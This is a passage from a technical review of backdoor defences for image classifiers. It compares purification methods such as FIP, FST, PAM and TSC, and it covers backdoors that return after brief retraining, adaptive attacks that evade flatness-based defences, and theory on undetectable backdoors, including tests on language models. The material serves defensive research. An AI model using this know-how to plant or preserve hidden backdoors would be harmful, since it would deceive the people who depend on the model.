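In the earlier model with two weights, FST can lower the trigger weight but FIP can't. The model's score is wx + vz, with original weights w = 2 and v = 10, and the trigger feature z is 0 on every clean image. All of FIP's gradients with respect to v are therefore zero, so v never changes. FST's penalty is 0.2 × (2w + 10v), which has a slope of 2 in v whatever the clean images contain, so v falls. Among weight vectors of the original length, the best solution is roughly w = 0.2 and v = −10.2.

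The patch no longer triggers label 1, but it now forces label 0 just as strongly. An image whose true label is 1 is therefore misclassified when it carries the patch. ASR is measured only on images from outside the attacker's target class, so it doesn't include this error.

Something similar may have happened in the real networks. After FST, ASR for BadNets was between 0.00 and 0.02% at the three lower poison rates, which is at most two of the 9,000 test images from other classes. The networks' clean accuracy was about 93%, so they misclassified around 700 of the 10,000 test images. If these errors were spread evenly, about 70 of the 9,000 images would be classified as airplanes, which is 0.8%. A network unaffected by the patch should have an ASR of about that size. The errors are unlikely to be spread evenly, but a gap this large suggests that the patch still influences the answer and now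 pushes it away from the attacker's class. The share of patched images that receive their true label would show whether it does, but Min and colleagues report only ASR and clean accuracy.

FST did very well by those two measures. It reduced ASR to less than 2% overall with just 50 clean images. It lowered ASR from 83.03% to 1.37% against Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to mix the features of poisoned and clean images. The original version failed on VGG19, whose classifier has several layers. Min and colleagues then applied the penalty to all of those layers, which brought the average ASR to 6.18%.

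### NGF in other hands

In the same experiments, Min and colleagues also tested NGF, FIP's predecessor, using its official code. The next table shows their ASRs on CIFAR-10, averaged over six attacks: BadNets, Blend, WaNet, SSBA, SIG and CLB. "SAM" is a simplified version of FT-SAM, whose code was not yet public.

| Poison rate | No treatment | SAM | NGF | ANP | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.8 | 11.5 | 13.0 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
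| 1% | 89.9 | 14.5 | 14.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.5% | 75.5 | 36.9 | 15.4 | 20.2 | 0.4 |

On average, the untreated backdoors get weaker as the poison rate falls, but SAM and NGF remove less of them. The pattern doesn't hold for every attack. With NGF, the ASR rose from 2.58% at a 5% poison rate to 10.16% at 0.5% for BadNets, but fell from 21.24% to 10.03% for Blend. ANP's average jumps in the last row almost entirely because it left CLB with an ASR of 98.17%. Min and colleagues also tried a range of pruning thresholds for ANP and reported results that had a low ASR and preserved the network's accuracy, an advantage no real defender has.

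For Blend, the 2023 NGF paper reports an ASR of 0.38% at a 10% poison rate, and the FIP paper gives the same figure. Min and colleagues report a much higher ASR, 21.24%, even at a 5% poison rate. The difference in poison rate may explain part of the gap, but the claim that NGF nearly eliminates this backdoor is fragile.

NGF did worse on larger tasks. With a pre-trained Swin transformer on Tiny ImageNet, the average ASR was 45.39% after NGF and 0.19% after FST. On CIFAR-100, NGF left an ASR of 9.80% but reduced average clean accuracy from 85.44% to 70.00%. This may be partly because a last layer for 100 or 200 classes has many more weights to fit than one for ten. FST also lost more than five percentage points of clean accuracy on each of these datasets.

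It is uncertain how much of this applies to FIP. FIP uses the same retention penalty as NGF, but it takes ordinary gradient steps and changes every layer, which could help it change the features that NGF leaves unchanged.

### The same attack with a different patch

These methods can fail even when the poison rate isn't low. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, tested eight existing defences at a poison rate of 10%, with clean sets 5% the size of the training data. They cite FIP as a fine-tuning defence but didn't test it.

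The table gives ASR in percent for BadNets and the average over all six attacks tested. SAU, or Shared Adversarial Unlearning, searches for small image changes that act like a trigger and trains the network to resist them.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: BadNets / average | GTSRB: BadNets / average |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 100 / 19.57 | 100 / 65.36 |
| ANP | 2.67 / 49.34 | 100 / 59.39 |
| RNP | 6.90 / 62.65 | 2.96 / 14.45 |
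| FT-SAM | 2.78 / 2.02 | 100 / 34.09 |
| FST | 100 / 39.93 | 100 / 35.53 |
| SAU | 1.29 / 1.14 | 0.00 / 0.09 |
| Iwahana and colleagues' method | 10.88 / 2.43 | 6.78 / 2.39 |

FST left the BadNets backdoor fully intact in Iwahana and colleagues' test, although Min and colleagues report an ASR of 0.01% for the same attack, dataset, architecture and poison rate. Both groups set α to 0.2, but Min and colleagues used a checkerboard patch as the trigger, while Iwahana and colleagues stamped a picture of a sunflower onto the images. The groups also trained the backdoored networks with different software and used clean sets of different sizes. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results, so a claim that FST works against BadNets means little without details of the patch and the training.

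In the FIP experiments by Karim and colleagues, RNP lowered ASR by an average of 92 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 37 here. The attacks overlap only partly, and RNP depends on a pruning threshold, but the gap supports the earlier impression that the backdoors in the FIP paper were unusually easy to remove.

Among the older methods, FT-SAM ranked second to SAU on CIFAR-10 but preserved clean accuracy better (92.86% against 89.96%). On the traffic signs of GTSRB, it failed completely against BadNets and left Blend with an ASR of 60.78%. SAU was the only older method with a low average ASR on both datasets.

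The new method gives fine-tuning something that FIP lacks, a substitute for images with the trigger. It works on the features just before the last layer. For each class k, it computes the smallest shift sₖ that makes the last layer assign every clean image to that class:

min of ½‖sₖ‖², where (wₖ − wⱼ)·(sₖ + hᵢ) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every clean image i

Here wₖ contains the last layer's weights for class k, and hᵢ is the feature vector of image i. A backdoor provides a shortcut to the attacker's class, so that class should need an unusually small shift. In the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, that class's shift was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations below the average over the classes, while the next smallest shift was at most 0.55 standard deviations below. The method then fine-tunes the network to give each clean image its true label both with and without the shift.

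The search identified the attacker's class in all the main tests, but the cutoff for "unusually small" depends on the dataset. Iwahana and colleagues set it at −2.0 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and at −3.5 for Tiny ImageNet, where even a network without a backdoor had a class at −2.45. They also used ASR, which a defender can't measure without the trigger, to help choose the weight of the shifted images in the loss, noting that on GTSRB some backdoors survived at lower weights.

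A low ASR is also not enough when clean images are scarce. With a clean set 1% the size of GTSRB's training data, the method lowered average ASR to 0.00%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.23% to 70.17%.

### Clean images from somewhere else

Researchers usually take the clean set from the same dataset as the training images. A company that downloads a network may not have any of those images and may have to photograph, download or generate its own. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, compared five sources for CIFAR-10, each supplying clean sets of the same size, 5% of the original training set:

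- clean images that the network had already seen in training
- images from the same dataset that they had held back from training
- images with altered brightness
- synthetic images from a generative model
- small versions of photographs from ImageNet

The tests covered seven attacks at a 10% poison rate and seven defences, not including FIP. Each experiment ran five times.

Defenses that used clean images from the training set preserved clean accuracy best, but they sometimes failed to remove the backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning, for example, struggled to remove the Blend backdoor with these images and did better with new ones. Fine-tuning barely changes a network that already fits the clean images. Unfamiliar images produce larger errors and so change the weights more, which disrupts the network's response to the trigger but also some of its performance on the ordinary task.

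For BadNets, the source made little difference to ASR, which was at most 3.23% for the methods and sources in the next table. It made a large difference to clean accuracy, given here in percent:

| Source of the clean set | ANP | Fine-tuning | FT-SAM | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from training | 89.03 | 88.72 | 90.20 | 86.79 |
| Altered brightness | 86.91 | 88.23 | 89.72 | 87.58 |
| Synthetic | 88.44 | 86.19 | 87.82 | 88.50 |
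| ImageNet | 82.74 | 76.42 | 79.66 | 79.87 |

Fine-tuning lost 12 points more with the ImageNet photographs than with held-back images. ANP lost about six points, perhaps because pruning only removes neurons and doesn't retrain the rest on the new photographs.

Synthetic images were a tolerable substitute for real ones on CIFAR-10 but not on Tiny ImageNet. On Tiny ImageNet, FT-SAM with synthetic images left a BadNets network with an ASR of 0.04% but a clean accuracy of only 15.39%. With real images, FT-SAM kept an average clean accuracy of about 52% on the same dataset in Zhu and colleagues' tests, but those tests used a different clean set and other attacks.

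A defender might not notice such a loss. If the ImageNet photographs are his only labelled images, he will also measure clean accuracy on them, and the network has just learned to classify that kind of photograph. The drop appears only on images like those in the original training set.

Wei and colleagues propose Guided Input Calibration, which makes small changes to each image before purification so that the suspect network classifies it more confidently as its true class. With the adjusted ImageNet photographs, clean accuracy rose from 76.42% to 85.06% for ordinary fine-tuning and from 79.66% to 86.99% for FT-SAM. On Tiny ImageNet, FT-SAM with adjusted synthetic images still reached only 39.62%.

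Using a backdoored network to guide the adjustments could reinforce the backdoor. The quickest way to raise such a network's confidence that an airplane is an airplane may be to add something that resembles the trigger, and the network would then be fine-tuned on the result. Wei and colleagues limit the size of the changes and report that the adjusted images don't look poisoned. ASR also stayed low in most of their tests, although FT-SAM left Blend's ASR at about 10% with the ImageNet photographs, whether or not they were adjusted.

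Their theorem doesn't rule the problem out. It considers a network with two classes and compares an adjusted image with a training image that has the same confidence p. If neither feature vector is longer than M, and W is the last layer's weight vector, then

(distance between the two feature vectors)² ≤ 4M² − (4/‖W‖²)·(log((1 − p)/p))²

At p = 0.5, the right side is 4M², so the bound holds for any two vectors of that length. It tightens only as the network becomes more confident. It also applies to every training image with the same confidence, including the poisoned ones, because the network classifies a patched frog as an airplane just as confidently. Being close to the training data therefore doesn't guarantee being close to the clean part of it.

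FIP uses the clean images to determine which weights its retention penalty protects, so images from an unfamiliar source may give a misleading ranking of the weights. But the penalty also keeps important weights near their original values, which might limit the drift that ruined FT-SAM's accuracy. Testing FIP with Wei and colleagues' image sets could show which effect is larger.

### How researchers usually test defences

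These failures are surprising partly because researchers don't routinely test defences under varied conditions. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences on security and AI. Over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, whereas ImageNet appeared in only about 20% of the papers. Most evaluations used visible patches and wrong labels. Few included clean-label attacks, and even fewer included attackers who knew the defence and tried to get around it. Few papers reported running time or memory, and many didn't adequately report what the defence does to a network without a backdoor.

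Results on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to other datasets, though a paper can test on those as well. Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using 15 or 16 defences (the paper gives both numbers). They found that good results on easy datasets often didn't carry over to harder ones, and that some defences did substantially worse than their original papers claimed.

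By these standards, Karim and colleagues tested FIP more broadly than most, and low poison rates and repeated runs are the more obvious gaps.

Abad and colleagues also criticise bias in the choice of settings. A researcher who knows the trigger can see which setting removes the backdoor, and the published ASR is then the best case for a defender who also knows the trigger. The ANP thresholds in Min and colleagues' comparison and the loss weight in Iwahana and colleagues' method show how easily this bias can arise.

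### An average can hide a damaged class

Clean accuracy has a weakness of its own, because it averages over classes. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, separate a network's overall accuracy after a repair from how well it keeps the accuracy it already had in each class. Let A(c) be the accuracy on class c. The change and the loss for that class are

R(c) = A(c) after repair − A(c) before repair

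D(c) = −R(c) if the class got worse, and 0 otherwise

When every class has the same number of test images, the change in overall accuracy is the average of R(c) over all classes. Gains in one class therefore offset losses in another, but D(c) excludes the gains.

Take an invented CIFAR-10 network that classifies 93% of every class correctly before purification:

| Class | ACC before (%) | ACC after (%) | Change (points) |
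|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 93.0 | 69.0 | −24.0 |
| Each of the other nine | 93.0 | 95.5 | +2.5 |
| Average | 93.00 | 92.85 | −0.15 |

If a paper reported only the average, readers would see a loss of 0.15 points, smaller than the differences between many runs, even though the network now gets 240 more airplanes wrong out of 1,000. In ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the same loss in one class would hardly change the average, even without gains in other classes to offset it.

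Song and colleagues found a similar case in a real network, trained on CIFAR-100 and carrying an input-aware backdoor. They repaired it with D3, which moves the weights away from their backdoored values. ASR fell to 0.05%, and average clean accuracy rose by 0.72 points. But in each of three repetitions, the worst-hit class lost 24 to 26 points of accuracy.

Part of such a loss could be due to chance, since each CIFAR-100 class has only 100 test images and picking the worst of 100 classes exaggerates the damage. If a fifth of the images in every class switched between right and wrong at random, the worst class would typically lose about 11 points. A loss of 24 points or more in all three repetitions is hard to explain by chance alone.

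Song and colleagues found losses in the attacker's class and in others, and the affected classes changed with the repair method and the experimental conditions. They therefore recommend reporting the largest D(c) and a summary of the worst-affected classes, as well as ASR and overall accuracy. The clean accuracies that Karim and colleagues report for FIP and FT-SAM are averages of the kind Song and colleagues criticise, so they don't show whether either method badly reduced accuracy on a particular class.

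Even accuracy by class doesn't show which individual predictions changed. In the invented example, the network recognises 930 of 1,000 frogs before purification and 955 afterwards. It might have gained 25 frogs and lost none, or gained 65 and lost 40. D is zero for frogs in both cases. To tell these cases apart, a defender would have to save the network's predictions before purification and compare them image by image with those made afterwards. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need clean images that weren't used for the repair. With 50 such images per class, a loss of 24 points would mean about 12 more errors, and a loss of two points would mean one.

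## Backdoors that survive or return after purification

Researchers usually measure ASR once, right after purification. A low value shows the original trigger has stopped working, but the network may still contain most of what it learned about the trigger. In tests of five purification methods, brief further training with one to ten poisoned images restored most backdoors. FIP wasn't among the five, but parts of its design suggest it could have the same weakness.

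### Removed or only disconnected

The small logistic model from earlier needs one more weight to show the difference. Suppose the patch affects the score through two weights in a row, u and v:

score = 2x + v·u·z

As before, x is 1 for images whose true label is 1 and −1 for the others, z is 1 when the patch is present, and label 1 is the attacker's target. With u = 5 and v = 2, the patch adds 10 to the score, which is enough to determine the predicted label.

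Suppose one purification method sets both u and v to zero, while another sets only v to zero and leaves u at 5. The two purified models give the same answer on every image, and both have an ASR of zero. But the second model still has a working patch detector, although the detector no longer affects the answer.

If training resumes on a single patched image with x = −1 and the attacker's label, 1, the model initially gives that label a probability of 12%, so the slope of the log-probability with respect to v is 0.88 × u. With u = 5, the slope is 4.4, and one step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises v to 0.44. The patch then adds 0.44 × 5 = 2.2 to the score, enough to flip the answer if the class weight stays at 2. If u and v were both 0, both slopes would be zero and the model couldn't relearn the patch. In a model that never had a backdoor, u and v would be small random weights. If both were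 0.1, the same step would raise the patch's contribution from 0.010 to only about 0.012.

This suggests testing purification by measuring how quickly the purified network relearns the trigger. If it learns no faster than a network that never had a backdoor, purification has removed the backdoor, whereas a backdoor that returns after a little training was only suppressed.

### A handful of poisoned images

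In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran this test on ANP, I-BAU, FT-SAM, FST (which largely the same group had developed) and BTI. BTI reconstructs a likely trigger and fine-tunes the network to ignore it. For comparison, they added exact purification, in which an ideal defender who knows the real trigger pastes it onto 10% of the clean set, keeps the true labels and fine-tunes the network on the result.

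They then trained each purified CIFAR-10 network for five more epochs on 1,000 images. The number of poisoned images among these was five for BadNets, one for Blend, ten for SSBA and two for CLB, compared with 2,500 in the original training data. The table gives ASR in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Network | Average before retraining | BadNets after | Blend after | SSBA after | CLB after |
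|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7 | 0.20 | 8.12 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| ANP | 1.5 | 100 | 54.93 | 82.74 | 97.92 |
| I-BAU | 2.9 | 100 | 100 | 93.99 | 99.29 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 100 | 78.93 | 72.20 | 97.91 |
| FST | 0.7 | 100 | 99.87 | 85.53 | 90.36 |
| BTI | 1.5 | 100 | 99.80 | 68.57 | 99.97 |
| Exact purification | 1.3 | 1.08 | 4.93 | 2.47 | 0.41 |

The networks purified with FST had the lowest ASR before retraining, but their ASR averaged 94% afterwards. ASR right after purification therefore didn't predict whether the repair would last. The owner couldn't have noticed the backdoor's return from clean accuracy either. For the BadNets network purified with FT-SAM, it was 92.85% before retraining and 92.89% after.

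The never-backdoored network is the most important comparison here, because any network can learn a backdoor from enough poisoned images. Min and colleagues kept the number of poisoned images low for this reason, and they report that ten BadNets images would have raised the healthy network's ASR significantly. The purified networks clearly learn the trigger faster, but the gap between five images and ten is small. A plot of ASR against the number of poisoned images for both kinds of network would show how many fewer images a purified network needs to learn the trigger.

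Most of the results on three architectures and three datasets were similar to those in the table, but there were exceptions. At a 1% poison rate, the Blend network purified with ANP had an ASR of only 0.82% after retraining. On a ResNet-50, the ASR of BadNets returned to only 17.94% after I-BAU.

An attacker can exploit this only if someone trains the purified network further on data the attacker has tampered with. That is plausible, since people routinely adapt downloaded networks to their own tasks, and five bad images in 1,000 are easy to miss. The danger is smaller for a network that nobody will train again.

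### The straight path back

To find out why exact purification held up, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored network, W₀, with those of the purified one, W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t)·W₀ + t·W₁

The mixture is the backdoored network at t = 0 and the purified one at t = 1. A weight that purification changed from 10 to 0 has the value 7 at t = 0.3. For each mixture, they measured the error on triggered test images (1 − ASR) instead of the loss.

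With the ordinary methods, ASR rose back above 20% in mixtures with t below 0.5. With exact purification, it stayed at 2% or less until t fell below about 0.2, where more than 80% of the mixture comes from the backdoored weights. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary purification stops too early. Once the trigger fails, purification moves the weights little further, so they stay close to the region where the trigger works, and a short round of training returns them to it.

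They also conclude that the backdoored and purified networks lie in separate basins of the loss, with a barrier between them. This is less convincing, because a barrier normally means that two networks both have low error and mixtures of them do worse than either. Successful purification gives the purified network a high backdoor error, so that error has to rise somewhere along the path between the two networks. On clean images, Min and colleagues found almost no barrier. Both networks therefore seem to be in the same basin for the ordinary task, as one would expect if purification mostly disconnects the trigger and changes little else.

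Also, t is a proportion of the path, not a distance. If exact purification moves the weights further overall, its halfway point is also further from the backdoored network, so the measurements can't show whether exact purification lasts because it moves the weights further or because it moves them in a better direction.

### Path-Aware Minimization

The remedy that Min and colleagues propose is Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), which deliberately overshoots. It solves

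min over W of L(W + ρ·d), where d = (W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖

Here L is the average loss over the clean set and over images with a trigger reconstructed by BTI, all with their true labels. The vector d has length 1 and points from the current weights towards the backdoored ones. Each update takes a step of length ρ in that direction, computes the gradient there and applies it to W. Unlike SAM, PAM doesn't need an extra gradient to find the direction of this step, because it gets it by subtraction. (At the very first update W equals W₀ and d is undefined, a case that the published algorithm doesn't address.)

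The logistic model with score 2x + vz shows why PAM overshoots. Suppose the backdoored model has v = 10, the class weight is fixed at 2, and the images with the reconstructed trigger are split evenly between the two classes. Ordinary fine-tuning on these images stops at v = 0, where the patch has no influence. With ρ = 0.5, PAM computes the gradient at v + 0.5, so it stops when v + 0.5 = 0, at v = −0.5. Any later training on poisoned images then has to raise v back to 0 before it can begin to restore the backdoor.

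At a 5% poison rate, the average results for a ResNet-18 were:

| Dataset | ACC untreated (%) | ACC after PAM (%) | ASR after PAM (%) | ASR after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.57 | 92.68 | 2.24 | 4.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.83 | 75.56 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 73.10 | 68.23 | 1.56 | 7.48 |

This is a large improvement on the older methods and, on CIFAR-10, close to the healthy network's 2.7%. Min and colleagues slightly overstate the result. They report an average ASR below 4.5% on all three datasets, which doesn't match their own figure for Tiny ImageNet, where SSBA's ASR climbed back to 14.26%. They also put the loss of clean accuracy at around 2%, but on Tiny ImageNet it is almost five points.

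A control experiment combined BTI's reconstructed triggers with SAM, a sharpness-aware optimiser. After retraining, ASR was between 92 and 100% for all four attacks. This combination therefore isn't enough to stop the backdoors returning, and the step towards the backdoored weights seems to prevent their return. The control was a weak comparison on Blend, though, because it left an ASR of 42.49% even before retraining.

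A larger ρ makes the repair more durable but lowers clean accuracy. On Blend, ρ = 0.1 left clean accuracy at 94.03%, but ASR rose to 33.29% after retraining. With ρ = 0.9, clean accuracy was 91.99% and ASR after retraining was 0.30%. Min and colleagues used 0.5 for Blend and SSBA but 0.9 for BadNets and CLB, which a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't do. For real use, they recommend choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a threshold such as 92%. This is sensible because the defender can use the largest ρ that the threshold allows.

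FIP's retention penalty does the opposite of FST's penalty, and it also works against this kind of overshoot. The frozen patterns in fast FIP are a further concern, because later training could strengthen a patch detector that the method has only weakened. Running the retraining test on FIP would show whether this matters in practice.

### Measuring what is left

Retraining is an indirect way to look for a surviving backdoor. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) compare networks' internal activity instead. Their backdoor existence coefficient uses three networks with the same architecture: the backdoored one (A), the purified one (D, for defence) and a clean one (C).

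1. In each layer of A, find the neurons whose output changes most when the trigger appears.
2. Record the outputs of the same neurons in all three networks on triggered images. Compute how similar D's outputs are to A's, and how similar C's are to A's. The similarity measure, centered kernel alignment, is 1 when two networks arrange the images in the same way.
3. Rescale the result in each layer so that the clean network scores 0 and the backdoored one scores 1, and average over the N layers.

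With S_DA for the similarity between D and A in a layer, and so on, this gives

coefficient = (1/N)·Σ over layers of (S_DA − S_CA)/(S_AA − S_CA)

If a layer's similarity to the same layer in the backdoored network is 0.4 in the clean network and 0.85 in the purified network, the layer contributes (0.85 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.75 to the coefficient. Zhu and colleagues compared three attacks and three defences and found that the coefficient stayed high even where ASR had fallen almost to zero, and they describe these backdoors as dormant.

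Part of that similarity may have nothing to do with the backdoor. The purified network started from the backdoored network's weights, so the two should respond similarly to most images, with or without the trigger. A clean network trained separately would have developed its own features. Computing the same coefficient for neurons that don't respond to the trigger would show how much of the similarity comes from the shared starting weights. Only a researcher who has the trigger and a clean network can compute the coefficient, so it can't help a defender decide whether a repair has worked.

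Both groups also reactivated backdoors without changing the purified weights, by adding a small extra change to the triggered image. Zhu and colleagues look for a single change that works on every triggered image, and tested this on nine attacks and eight defences. Min and colleagues make a different change for each image. On CIFAR-10, their method raised the ASR of purified networks by about 66 points on average. On networks purified with a different method from the one the attack was built for, the average ASR was 32.1%. Building the attack requires the outputs of a retrained copy as well as queries to the purified network, although they describe it as needing only the queries.

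Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can also fool a network that never had a backdoor. Such an attack is therefore evidence of a surviving backdoor only if the same changes fail on a clean network. The first version of Min and colleagues' attack also worked on the clean network, so they added a term to prevent this. The final version had little effect on the clean network, which makes their result better evidence of a surviving backdoor than a high success rate alone would be.

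### A detour through weight symmetry

*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), a method that moves the weights along a curve instead of a straight line. TSC uses the fact that swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the function the network computes. Every backdoored network therefore has an enormous number of equivalent copies with different weights.

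Mixing two of these copies can weaken the backdoor. Take an invented network with two neurons and no activation function. The first neuron detects the class feature x and has an outgoing weight of 2, and the second detects the patch z and has an outgoing weight of 10, so the score is 2x + 10z. In the rearranged copy the neurons have swapped places. If we average the two sets of weights, each neuron responds half to x and half to z and has an outgoing weight of 6. The score becomes

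2 × 6 × (0.5x + 0.5z) = 6x + 6z

On a patched image with x = −1, the score falls from 8 to 0, so the patch no longer outweighs the class. In a real network, averaging scrambles the ordinary features as well, and the mixture also does badly on clean images. TSC therefore uses a Bézier curve whose middle it can adjust:

γ(t) = (1 − t)²·θ_A + 2t(1 − t)·θ_M + t²·θ_B

The ends θ_A and θ_B are the original network and its rearranged copy. Training on the clean set moves θ_M until the networks along the curve classify clean images well. No triggered images take part, so nothing directly repairs the response to the trigger. The full procedure is:

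1. Copy the network and rearrange the copy's neurons so that each layer's outputs on clean images differ as much as possible from the original's.
2. Train a curve between the two and take the network at t = 0.4.
3. Rearrange this network's neurons to match the original as closely as possible, train another curve between it and the original, and again take the network at t = 0.4. This recovers much of the lost clean accuracy.
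4. Fine-tune the result slightly and start again, for three rounds in total.

An older method, Mode Connectivity Repair, draws its curve between the backdoored network and a slightly fine-tuned copy. Both ends have the same neurons in the same places, and the backdoor often works all along the curve. For the Blend attack on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poison rate, the older method left an ASR of 99.01%, compared with 10.53% for TSC.

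Peng and colleagues gave the defender 5% of the training data and tested poison rates between 0.5% and 5%. TSC brought ASR below 15%, their criterion for success, in every test on CIFAR-10 and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. That criterion is lenient, because at the highest ASR after TSC, 12.63%, an attacker who could try ten images would have about a 74% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. TSC also reduced clean accuracy on the ImageNet subset, from 84.90% to 75.88% for Blend at a 1% poison rate.

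They also prove a theorem implying that rearranging the neurons raises an upper bound on the average loss along the curve. A higher bound allows a higher loss on triggered images but doesn't guarantee one. The bound also rises for clean images, which is why the method needs the second curve.

The main tests measure ASR immediately after purification, so they don't show whether retraining on a few poisoned images would restore the backdoor. TSC moves the network away from the backdoor without training it to ignore a trigger. Exact purification, which includes that training, was the most durable repair in the experiments by Min and colleagues. It would be useful to compare the two methods under the same retraining test.

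### Attackers who expect a flatness defence

The attackers so far ignored the defence. An attacker who knows that the defender will flatten the loss could try to train a backdoored network whose loss is already flat. Karim and colleagues simulated this with BadNets on CIFAR-10 by adding a sharpness penalty to the attacker's training, and then purified the network with fast FIP.

| Strength of the attacker's penalty | ASR before / after FIP (%) | ACC before / after FIP (%) |
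|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 1.86 | 92.96 / 89.32 |
| 0.05 | 95.87 / 3.61 | 92.52 / 86.91 |
| 0.1 | 87.74 / 5.37 | 92.26 / 86.14 |
| 0.5 | 76.04 / 6.95 | 91.68 / 85.73 |

Karim and colleagues count this as a success for FIP, and an ASR of 6.95% is much better than 76.04%. But the penalty almost quadrupled the ASR after purification, which is the only ASR that matters against a defender who always purifies. Purification also reduced clean accuracy more, by 5.95 points at the strongest penalty compared with 3.64 without the penalty. The ASR after purification was still rising at the strongest penalty they tried, so the table doesn't show how far an attacker could raise it.

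They argue that the attack weakens because a smoother network makes a backdoor harder to insert. The penalty may also hinder BadNets by slowing the learning of wrong labels, as Jastrzębski and colleagues found a penalty on the Fisher trace can do. This could happen whether or not a backdoor needs a sharp minimum.

FIP lowered ASR by 69 points in this test, though it would have had less sharpness to remove if the attacker's penalty made the network flat. Ordinary training on the clean images probably caused most of that drop, as it did when Karim and colleagues left out the trace penalty. They report no eigenvalues for these networks, so it isn't certain how flat the networks were.

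This attacker mostly just borrowed a term from the defence. Other researchers have since developed attacks that account for the shape of the loss from the start, and Peng and colleagues included two of them, SBL and SAPA, in their tests. The table shows ASR on CIFAR-10 at a 1% poison rate.

| Attack | No treatment | ANP | FT-SAM | SAU | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 74.73 | 0.04 | 1.57 | 2.06 | 1.26 |
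| SBL with the BadNets trigger | 88.64 | 81.48 | 59.58 | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| SAPA | 99.97 | 92.68 | 79.80 | 1.96 | 7.41 |

ANP and FT-SAM nearly eliminated the ordinary BadNets backdoor but failed against the other two. Both methods rely on the backdoor making the network unusually sensitive to changes in its weights, and an attacker can apparently avoid causing that sensitivity. SAU, which perturbs the images instead of the weights, still worked against those two, as did TSC, although SAU's clean accuracy on BadNets fell to 65.38%. FIP relies on the same reasoning as the methods that failed, so its own adaptive test, which used a single attack, is weak evidence of its robustness.

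### What theory can and can't guarantee

Karim and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee that FIP removes a backdoor. They consider provable defences necessary for safety-critical systems but leave them to future work.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test detects, which limits what any defender can prove. One of the paper's constructions works for any model and uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature but anyone can check one. The backdoor responds to inputs that carry a valid signature. A tester who can only query the model has no practical way to find such an input, because that would require forging a signature.

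Their other construction defeats a tester who can also see the weights and the training data. It covers particular algorithms that fit a model on top of randomly drawn features. The attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and data but tampers with the random numbers. This result is much narrower, and it doesn't show that an attacker could do the same to a ResNet-18 trained in the usual way.

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable, because purification doesn't depend on detection. In the random-feature case, a defender with the training data could discard the suspect features, draw new ones and fit the model again. This would remove the backdoor, because it entered only through the random numbers. But the defender would have to repeat the training he had paid someone else to do.

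Removal without detection is also possible when the correct answers have a known algebraic structure. Suppose that the inputs are strings of bits and the correct answer f(x) is 1 when an odd number of certain bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Write x ⊕ r for the string x with its bits flipped wherever r has a 1. For any r,

f(x) = f(x ⊕ r) ⊕ f(r)

To classify x without knowing the trigger or the model's weights, the defender draws r at random, queries the model on x ⊕ r and on r, and combines the outputs. Each query by itself is a uniformly random string, even if x carries a trigger, so the attacker can't control it. If the model is wrong on 1% of random strings, the combined output is right at least 98% of the time. A majority vote over 11 independent draws of r then fails less than once in ten million cases.

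The guarantee comes entirely from the structure of the correct labels, which has to hold whatever the attacker did to the model. The correct labels for photographs have no such structure. If we scramble a photograph of a frog with random pixels, we can't learn anything about the frog from the label of the result.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only poison the training data cannot install a backdoor whose trigger rule is too hard for a defender to learn. The proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who can also choose the random numbers or alter the model. Let V(x) be 1 if the input x carries a trigger and 0 if it doesn't. If training on m poisoned and ordinary examples produces a network whose backdoor fires on the right inputs, the training procedure has learned V from those examples. A defender who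 has m examples marked as triggered or not can run the same procedure and also learn V.

The error carries over as well. Write ε₁ for the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor fails to fire, and ε₀ for the share of other inputs on which it fires by mistake. The defender's copy of the rule is then wrong on a fraction

ε₁·Pr(V = 1) + ε₀·Pr(V = 0)

of inputs. If ε₁ is 2%, ε₀ is 0.1% and a tenth of the inputs carry the trigger, that is 0.29%. Kaneko also tested the idea on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on a secret that was easy to learn from examples, the attack and the reconstruction succeeded together, and when the secret was cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

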